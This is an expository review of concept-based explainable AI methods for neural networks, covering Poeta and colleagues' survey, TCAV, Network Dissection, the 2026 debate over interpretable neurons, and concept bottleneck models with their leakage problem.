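# Concept-based explainable AI as surveyed by Poeta and co-authors

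## The survey and how it sorts the methods

Concept-based explainable artificial intelligence, or C-XAI, is a family of methods that explain a neural network's output in terms people already use. For a bird classifier, an older method would mark the pixels that mattered, while a concept-based one would report that the classifier relied on "hooked beak" or "green feathers". The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2020, and most of them deal with image classifiers. Poeta, Ciravegna and three colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino surveyed some forty methods and sorted them into nine categories in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

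A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers it computes for a given input, such as a photograph, are called activations. A layer with 512 units produces 512 activations, which serve as the coordinates of a point in the layer's latent space. Photographs that the network treats similarly tend to lie close together in this space. Ordinary training doesn't assign a meaning to each activation, so the network is hard to interpret even when all its activations are visible.

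### What a heat map leaves out

The usual way to explain an image classifier's decision is with a heat map (also called a saliency map or attribution map), a copy of the photograph with brighter colours where the pixels mattered more. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe two closely related methods among the many for making one. In the first, the researcher covers a patch of the photograph with grey, reruns the network, records how far the score for a class such as "parrot" falls, and repeats this for the next patch. In the second, the researcher computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel.

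Poeta and colleagues list several known faults in such methods. Some maps hardly change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones, and small edits to the data can make a map misleading without changing the prediction. Better engineering might fix these faults, but the main complaint would remain. A map shows "where the network is looking" but not "what the network is seeing", that is, which property of the bright region the network used.

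In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a heat map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's black eye and the red stripe on its head, but viewers have to guess whether the stripe's colour, its shape, or both mattered. Maps for bird photographs also nearly always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, gives a more extreme example, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can be essentially identical for the same photograph.

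There is some evidence from users too. Yeh and colleagues recount an experiment with pictures that had a caption printed at the bottom, such as a taxi with the word "cab". One model relied on the caption and another on the object, and 50 people had to work out which was which. With heat maps 52% got it right, about as many as would by guessing. With concept scores almost everybody did. This is odder than it looks, because the caption and the taxi sit in different parts of the picture, so a map that showed only "where" should have been enough. Either the maps failed at their own job or people could not read them. The comparison also favoured the concept scores, since the experimenters knew the two candidate concepts beforehand and supplied them. (Been Kim, a co-author of the chapter, led the original work.)

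Poeta and colleagues also say that concept explanations are more stable under small changes to the input. But in discussing weaknesses, they report attacks that undercut this claim by changing the concepts that supposedly explain a prediction without changing the prediction itself.

### The review and its predecessors

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* first appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 20 December 2023, and ACM Computing Surveys published a revised version in 2025. It covers peer-reviewed papers from 2017 to July 2023 in top-ranked AI conferences and journals, plus influential works that those papers cite. The team searched five digital libraries for "concept-based" or "prototype" together with terms such as "interpretability", and followed citations in both directions. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and agreed on the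 final list. They do not report how many papers each step removed, which makes the selection hard to repeat.

For every method they recorded what they count as 13 dimensions of analysis, among them the type of concept, the kind of data, any loss of accuracy and whether the method's inventors ran a user study. (The list itself has 14 entries.)

Poeta and colleagues are wrong to call their survey the first systematic review of C-XAI and to write that no existing survey concentrates on the subject. Schwalbe's *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) had already presented an "in-depth and systematic review" of more than 30 methods, with a taxonomy. Schwalbe followed references outward from four founding papers, added a keyword search on Google Scholar, and filtered the results by title and abstract. The review covers both methods that examine a finished network and networks with concepts built in,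 and it names an earlier review by Kazhdan and colleagues from 2021. The chapter by Yeh and colleagues and *From Neural Activations to Concepts* by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) also review the field, though neither describes a systematic search. The latter came out two months before the preprint of Poeta and colleagues' survey. The survey does not cite the reviews by Schwalbe, Yeh and colleagues, or Lee and colleagues.

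The claim holds only for the survey's breadth. Schwalbe's review included only methods that tie a concept to a vector or region of latent space, and Lee and colleagues had already criticized it for covering only computer vision. Poeta and colleagues cover text, graphs, tables and video as well as images, and they add advice on choosing a method.

### Four kinds of concept, three kinds of explanation

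Authors in this field use the word "concept" loosely. Poeta and colleagues distinguish four types and illustrate each with a bird classifier.

A symbolic concept is an attribute that people define in advance, such as "beak". Using one generally requires photographs in which someone has marked it. An unsupervised concept basis is a set of clusters that the network forms without such marks. For example, a network that classifies a green species may group pictures of green birds together in its latent space. A clustering algorithm can extract the group, which a person then has to name. A prototype is a training example, or part of one, that the network keeps in its weights for comparison, such as the patch of a photograph that shows a parrot's hooked beak. A textual concept is a phrase from a description of the class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". A language model can write the phrase,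 which the network then receives as a vector.

These four types differ more in where the concept comes from than in what it is, so a concept such as a hooked beak could belong to any of them.

An appendix to the survey gives a stricter definition of a concept, taken from formal concept analysis. The definition requires a collection of objects, a list of attributes, and a record of which object has which attribute. For a set of objects $X$, let $X'$ be the attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes $B$, let $B'$ be the objects that have all of them. The pair $(X, B)$ is a formal concept when $X' = B$ and $B' = X$. Suppose the hooked-beaked birds in some collection are exactly the green ones. Then the two attributes make a formal concept together, but neither does on its own. A network trained on photographs of that collection could rely on either attribute, and it would be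 impossible to determine which from the photographs alone. The survey does not use this definition to sort the methods.

Explanations come in three types. A class-concept relation links a concept to an output, either as a number for how much "beak" matters to "parrot" or as a logical rule such as Beak → Parrot. A node-concept association links a concept to a particular unit inside the network, such as one that activates whenever a beak is in the picture. A concept visualization marks the part of the input that best represents the concept. Poeta and colleagues acknowledge that for a symbolic concept this closely resembles an ordinary heat map. However, the map highlights "beak" instead of "parrot", so the viewer knows what the bright region should contain. Many methods provide more than one type.

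Later work has kept these distinctions and separated some of them. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) cites the survey on how concept explanations differ, then treats a model's architecture separately from the source of its concepts. It is less clear whether the field now has a common vocabulary. In a July 2026 talk, *Concept-based Explainable AI (C-XAI)*, Ciravegna (2026) said that a unified categorization and a precise definition were still missing. That sentence repeats the survey's abstract almost word for word, so it may be weak evidence of the field's current state.

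### From three questions to nine categories

Poeta and colleagues arranged the methods as a decision tree for choosing one. The user answers at most three questions. The first is whether the model can be changed. If it can't, because it is finished or belongs to someone else, the user is limited to post-hoc methods, which explain a trained network without changing it. If it can, the user may choose an explainable-by-design model, in which a layer represents concepts and the prediction depends on them. The second question concerns concept labels, and the last varies with the branch.

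| Can the model change? | Concept labels? | What decides | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | User wants to link concepts to classes | Post-hoc, class-concept relation | TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept |
| No | Yes | User wants to link concepts to units | Post-hoc, node-concept association | Network Dissection, which matches single units to labelled image regions |
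| No | No | – | Post-hoc, unsupervised | ACE, which clusters fragments of images |
| Yes | Yes | Labels are on the task's own data | Joint training | Concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then the class from them |
| Yes | Yes | Labels are on other data | Concept instillation | Concept Whitening, which turns the axes of a trained layer until they line up with concepts |
| Yes | No | User wants clusters | Unsupervised concept basis | SENN, which learns concepts by rebuilding the input from them |
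| Yes | No | User wants examples | Prototype-based | ProtoPNet, which compares image patches with stored ones |
| Yes | A few | – | Hybrid | CBM-AUC, a bottleneck model with extra unlabelled concepts |
| Yes | No | An outside model can create them | Generative | Label-free CBM, which gets its concepts from a language model |

The tree sorts methods by what the user has available, but it does not show how far to trust their explanations. The authors address that in their remarks on each family. Post-hoc methods do not reduce the network's accuracy, but they cannot guarantee that the network uses the concepts. Explainable-by-design models do represent the concepts, and a person can correct a concept and watch the output change, though the simpler models lose accuracy. The authors add that explainable-by-design models require training from scratch. That does not fit their own instillation category,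 whose methods start from a trained network and alter one layer.

Prototype models classify by resemblance. ProtoPNet compares every patch of a new photograph with each stored patch, takes the best match as that prototype's score, and weighs the scores for each class. Its accuracy was up to 3.5% lower than that of ordinary networks, though a later version whose prototypes shift their parts to fit the picture did better. The problem in the Northern Flicker example partly remains, since a stored patch with a red stripe does not show whether colour or shape made the match.

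Hybrid models suit a dataset with labels for only a few concepts. Some units learn the labelled concepts, while others learn concepts without labels, usually by being trained to keep enough information to reconstruct the image. CBM-AUC adds these extra units to improve accuracy, while another model, GlanceNets, is designed to learn concepts that better track how the images vary. In both models, someone still has to work out what the unlabelled units represent.

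Generative models replace the human labeller with other AI models. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prompted the language model GPT-3 to list the features most important for recognizing each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates, and phrases too close to the name of a class, which would explain nothing. They then used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, to score how well each phrase matched each training photograph. They trained one unit per phrase to follow those scores, dropped the units that followed them badly, and fitted a final layer that uses 25 to 35 concepts per class.

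On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, their model reached 72% accuracy, against 76% for the ordinary network it started from. The method saves a lot of labour, but any mistake CLIP makes about a phrase can carry over to the unit named after that phrase. The survey's tables list only two generative models. Many more have followed, but *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes such a model, with about 50 concepts behind each class on average, as "hardly explainable".

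### How researchers test the explanations

The survey's appendix describes 24 metrics. Fifteen concern the effect of concepts on predictions or on accuracy. One of these looks for the smallest set of concepts whose removal does the most damage to accuracy. Another, completeness, measures whether a set of concepts is enough to reproduce what the model does. Yeh and colleagues define it as

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_{\text{random}}}{a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{random}}}$$

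where $a_{\text{model}}$ is the model's accuracy, $a_{\text{random}}$ the accuracy of guessing, and $a_{\text{concepts}}$ the best accuracy that anyone can recover from the concept scores alone. If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing 10% and the concepts 70%, completeness is 0.75.

Their worked example shows that a low completeness score need not mean that most of the concepts are wrong. A model reports whether an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are "yes", and each input is an independent coin toss. If every input is treated as a concept, the full set has completeness 1. Leaving out just one drops completeness to 0, because the others carry no information about the answer.

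The other nine metrics concern the concepts themselves. They include the distance between predicted concepts and human labels, the overlap between a unit's active region and the labelled region, and purity, which is high when a concept occurs in only one class. Several need concept labels, so researchers often cannot apply them to methods that work without labels, except on a test dataset.

Some of the names in the list are ambiguous. "Completeness" appears twice, the second time for how well a concept covers a class. "Faithfulness" is defined as how well the concept scores predict the correct label, but the word more often means how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. A set of concepts could do well by the first definition and badly by the second.

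Studies with people test whether an explanation makes sense, whether a discovered concept is coherent, and whether the explanation is useful. To test coherence, researchers often show people a handful of images, one of them from a different concept, and ask for the odd one out. To test the usefulness of CRAFT, a post-hoc method that finds concepts without labels, its developers had people study explanations and then predict the model's decisions on new images. This is more demanding than asking whether an explanation seems reasonable, since a false explanation can seem reasonable too.

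According to the appendix tables, only 14 of the 40 methods had a user study of any kind (8 of the 16 post-hoc methods and 6 of the 24 explainable-by-design models). One would expect the reverse, since by-design models are meant to be readable by people. Of the nine by-design models that learn from labelled concepts, only the logic explained networks, which express their predictions as rules, had a user study.

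The count is slightly off and should be 15 of 40. Poeta and colleagues mark Label-free CBM as having no user study, but their text correctly mentions one, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe in their abstract as a large-scale user evaluation. The appendix also covers a somewhat different set of methods from the main tables, which list 42, and a tick shows only that a study took place, not its size or result.

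The review window matters more than these slips. Of the 42 methods in the main tables, 37 handle images and six handle text. Work on large language models appears almost entirely in a short passage on emerging trends, which cites papers up to 2025 that the search rules did not cover. The exception is SparseCBM, a 2024 text classifier that is in the main tables despite falling outside the window. The same passage has one sentence on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. A later closing date alone might not have added that work, because the rules favour peer-reviewed venues and the sparse-autoencoder paper the survey cites, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, appeared in the company's own online series.

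## Looking for a named concept in a trained network

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) can check, for example, whether a trained image classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes, and it gives the result as a single number. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which Poeta and colleagues class as post-hoc. Network Dissection, from the same year, instead attaches concept names to the network's individual units. Both methods require a person to choose the concepts and supply labelled pictures of them.

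### From example pictures to a score

The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one chosen layer, and trains a linear probe, a classifier that separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length 1.

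The analyst then turns to pictures of zebras. For each one, the gradient of the zebra score gives the rate at which the score would change with each activation in the layer. The dot product of this gradient with the CAV is the rate at which the score would change if the activations moved slightly in the "striped" direction:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the CAV of concept $C$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures, $X_k$, for which the result is positive:

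$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of pictures in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of pictures in } X_k}$$

Take a layer with only two units, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and four photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Dot product with the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

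Three of the four dot products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if every gradient were a thousand times smaller. It would also be 0.75 if the last dot product were −20, although a move towards "striped" would then lower the zebra score on average. The TCAV score therefore measures how often a move towards a concept raises the class score, not by how much. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the sizes into account.

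Another problem is that even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, and a meaningless CAV can score high by chance. This is easiest to see when everything after the chosen layer is linear, because the gradient is then the same for every picture and practically any CAV scores either 0 or 1.

To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures. They then run a t-test on whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In one layer, the test eliminated "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras. However, with 500 runs the test can detect very small differences. If the scores vary by about 0.1 between runs, an average of 0.52 passes easily. The test also varies only the random pictures, so it doesn't protect against badly chosen pictures of the concept.

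Most of the results on two widely used classifiers were unsurprising, such as "red" mattering for fire engines. Some were more useful. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone holding one.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to make the network give that sign less weight.

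### The experiment with captions

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what the network relies on, so Kim and colleagues built a case where they could find out. They printed a one-word caption on each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber and trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct one. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly.

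For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from four networks and from captions that are far easier to isolate than most concepts.

The heat maps in the user test described earlier, in which people did little better than guessing, came from two of these networks. One had been trained with only correct captions and the other with only random ones, and each participant saw maps for just one network. In each of six tasks, participants looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were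 right.

In this test, Kim and colleagues showed participants only heat maps, and themselves compared the answers with TCAV's output. Yeh and colleagues write that almost everybody succeeded with concept scores, which does not match the original paper. The test shows that people misread heat maps, but not that they read concept scores well.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave people concept explanations, though not TCAV scores. Their 125 participants saw weighted lists of concepts and had to predict a model's output. With eight concepts they were right 64.8% of the time, against 60.0% for people who saw example pictures instead, a small gain given how widely individual results varied. Participants recognized 71.7% of the concepts in a picture when the list had eight concepts, but 56.8% when it had 32.

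### One unit or many

TCAV looks for a concept in a direction that may involve every unit in a layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for concepts in single units. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. In an image network a unit (or filter) produces a small map of where in the picture it is active. Bau and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, enlarged the map to the size of the picture, and compared the active region with the labelled region for each concept:

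$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the region where unit $k$ is active in picture $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, and the sums run over the pictures. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 2,000, and they share 150, the result is 150/2,850, or about 0.05. The unit passes, although 85% of its active region lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

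They also asked people whether the labels fitted, testing units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few names for simple patterns.

Their best evidence that single units matter comes from a rotation, in which they replaced the 256 units of one layer with random blends of all 256. The next layer could exactly undo the rotation, so the network's outputs would not change. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If concepts lay equally in all directions, the rotation should not have changed that number.

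Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, replied that a unit can match a concept without carrying most of the information about it. For each Broden concept, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer and compared the weighted combination with the best single filter. The combination marked the concept's region at least as well for 76% to 92% of concepts, depending on the layer, and recognized whether the concept was present at least as well for 85% to 90%. This is expected, since a single filter is a combination with one non-zero weight. The size of the gap is more informative, and for some colours combinations did up to four times as well.

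In the last convolutional layer, recognition of most types of concept stopped improving at about 50 filters, but recognition of scenes stopped improving at about 15. Concepts also shared filters. One filter was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

This is consistent with the rotation result, because units can line up with concepts far better than random directions do and still be insufficient on their own. Fong and Vedaldi also found that, from the third layer on and for about 80% of concepts, the filters that did well alone tended to get larger weights in the combination.

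### The dispute in 2026

By 2023 many researchers had stopped looking for concepts in single units, or neurons. Anthropic (2023) called many neurons "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and cited one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. This led researchers to use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in learned combinations of neurons.

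Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. The apparent mixtures mostly come from a neuron's job widening step by step. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

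Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a changed architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with at least 99% after the change. This suggests that the mixtures are not inevitable, but it helps less with explaining a network of the old design. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as "one thing".

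A large part of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept. Fong and Vedaldi gave the torso filter as an example of a filter that several concepts share, but it could equally be described as detecting one concept, animal torsos. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, partly avoid the problem by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the writer of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it contributes "John" to the output.

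Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. So Fong and Vedaldi are still right that a concept can be spread over many neurons, even if each one is readable.

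Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model could be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Switching off the weakest 92% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

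A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the switching-off test to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% to 22%, while the count per word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has one job, then, a full explanation of one prediction could involve a vast number of readable parts.

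A trained probe still seems the better tool for someone who already has a concept in mind. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Whether the network uses the concept

A probe can find a concept that the network does not use to make its prediction. For example, a network that sorts vehicles by shape may still carry enough information about colour for a probe to pick out the red ones. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* therefore groups Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV under "concept detection", the task of checking whether the activations retain information about a concept.

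TCAV goes further than the other two, because the gradient shows whether the class score would respond to a move along the CAV. But the CAV may also represent things that often appear with the concept. When Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the suits. A high TCAV score for "CEO" might therefore reflect sensitivity to suits. Similarly, a "striped" CAV trained on pictures where most of the striped things stand on grass will partly point towards grass.

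A more direct approach is to change the concept in the picture and see what happens to the output. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept $C_0$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)]$$

$I$ is a picture, $g$ is the process that generates pictures, and $do$ means setting the concept to present or absent while the rest of the process stays the same. If the average zebra probability is 0.8 with stripes and 0.3 without, the effect is 0.5. Unlike a TCAV score, this number reflects the size of the effect, though opposite effects in different pictures can cancel out.

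The edited pictures can be hard to produce. Removing a caption is easy, and Kim and colleagues did essentially that to find out which networks relied on captions. But removing a zebra's stripes without altering anything else requires a good image generator, and any side effect of the edit becomes part of the measured effect. Where such edits are possible, they are better evidence that a network uses a concept than a TCAV score is.

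Ramaswamy and colleagues also point out that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognizes the parts and then infers the room from them. The comparison somewhat favors the classes, though, because a whole network was trained to recognize the scene classes, while each concept had only a linear probe on features from a network trained for another task.

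### The choice of pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the explanation depends heavily on the probe dataset, the labelled pictures used to find the concepts. For one scene-classifying network, they computed CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal, both parts of Broden. They compared the two CAVs for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was only about 0.08 (their text gives 0.078 and their table 0.087). The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Yet most of the CAVs recognized their concept well in the dataset they came from.

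Two vectors with a low cosine can still give the same TCAV scores. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but both have a positive dot product with the gradient (1, 1). Still, if two sets of rocks give nearly unrelated vectors, it is hard to call either one the network's representation of "rock".

Other methods had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units with Network Dissection, and 60 of them got very different labels from the two datasets. For example, one unit was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A simpler method, which fits the network's predictions to the labelled concepts, explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard using ADE20k, but by plaything and road using Pascal.

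They suspect the cause is how often each concept occurs. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They advise choosing probe pictures that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible but often impractical, because analysts have mostly used whichever datasets already had concept labels. The advice is easier to follow with TCAV than with Network Dissection, since a few dozen suitable pictures may be enough and nobody has to outline the concept in them.

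*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 extension of TCAV that scores how much a concept contributes to a single prediction and maps where in the picture the network detects it. An analyst could use the map to notice that a "striped" CAV responds to grass, but would still have to collect the example pictures by hand.

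*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits concept scores by altering regions of a picture and measuring how each score changes. On photographs of the retina, reliability varied between concepts and between the two systems that produced the scores. This kind of audit can show that a score for "blood vessels" depends on the vessels, but it cannot show that a diagnosis depends on the score.

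## Building named concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores a picture on a list of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. With TCAV, it is uncertain whether the network uses a concept that a probe finds. A CBM avoids that problem because the picture can affect the prediction only through the scores. But the scores can carry more information than the concept names suggest, and researchers have argued since 2021 about how much this matters.

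### From picture to concepts to class

The idea dates from at least 2009, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a general recipe for neural networks. One layer has exactly one unit per concept, and training pushes each unit's output towards people's labels for its concept. The part of the network up to this layer, $g$, turns a picture $x$ into concept scores, and the rest, $f$, turns the scores into a class. Each part has a loss, a number that grows with its errors.

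In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and meets the scores from $g$ only once the model is in use. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its scores, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the true class of picture $i$, $c_j^{(i)}$ its label for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ the weight on getting the concepts right. With $\lambda$ near 0, the model is almost an ordinary network and can put whatever helps into the concept layer.

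Koh and colleagues tried all three on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (with linear probes) |

Joint training closed most of the accuracy gap to the ordinary network. The bottleneck also helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds in this test, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share each concept, so a concept is less closely linked to any one background than a species is.

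The main attraction is the intervention, in which a person corrects a concept score and the model recomputes the class. Suppose a model has three concepts and $f$ is a weighted sum. It receives a photograph of a parrot:

| Concept | Predicted score | Weight for "parrot" | Weight for "woodpecker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.1 | 3 | −2 |
| Green feathers | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Red head stripe | 0.5 | −1 | 3 |

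"Parrot" gets 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.0 and "woodpecker" gets −0.2 + 0 + 1.5 = 1.3, so the model predicts "woodpecker". A person who can see the hooked beak then sets the score for that concept to 1. "Parrot" now gets 3.7 and "woodpecker" gets −0.5, so the model predicts "parrot".

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with recorded labels. On knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others, but it did best once all ten concepts were correct, because its $f$ was trained on true concept labels. In a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate.

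Corrections also helped on CUB, but the way the pictures were labelled makes the improvement look larger than it should. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every picture of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows in the collection have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. Correcting the scores therefore gradually gives the model the species' list of attributes. They corrected only attributes of visible parts and called the results optimistic.

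### Vectors in place of scores

A short list of scores may not contain enough information to identify the class. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, therefore replaced each score with a vector. For every concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the picture, $\hat{c}^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}^-$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat{p}$ that the concept is present:

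$$\hat{c} = \hat{p}\,\hat{c}^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^-$$

The model predicts the class from the mixed vectors. A person can correct a concept by setting $\hat{p}$ to 1 or 0. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues report that the model is at least as accurate as ordinary networks and improves more from corrections than standard CBMs do.

The drawback is that the probabilities a person can read no longer determine the class on their own. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, a common setting, the prediction depends on 1,792 numbers, but the user sees only 112 probabilities. Two photographs can both have a probability of 0.9 for "hooked beak" and still have quite different vectors for it. Setting the probability to 1 doesn't remove the difference, because the model computes the "present" vector from each photograph.

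### Leakage

Leakage is information about the class that reaches the prediction through concept scores or vectors but is not part of the named concepts. It can happen with plain scores too. If a model tends to score "hooked beak" at 0.99 for parrots and 0.90 for eagles, $f$ can separate the two birds by the decimals, though both have hooked beaks. Formally, the score $\hat{C}_i$ leaks when it carries more information about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

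$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on pictures that included no 4s or 5s. The true answer for both concepts was always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even, yet the model did much better than chance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes this to the model's score for each concept being a projection of the picture, since even a few projections preserve some of the picture's structure.

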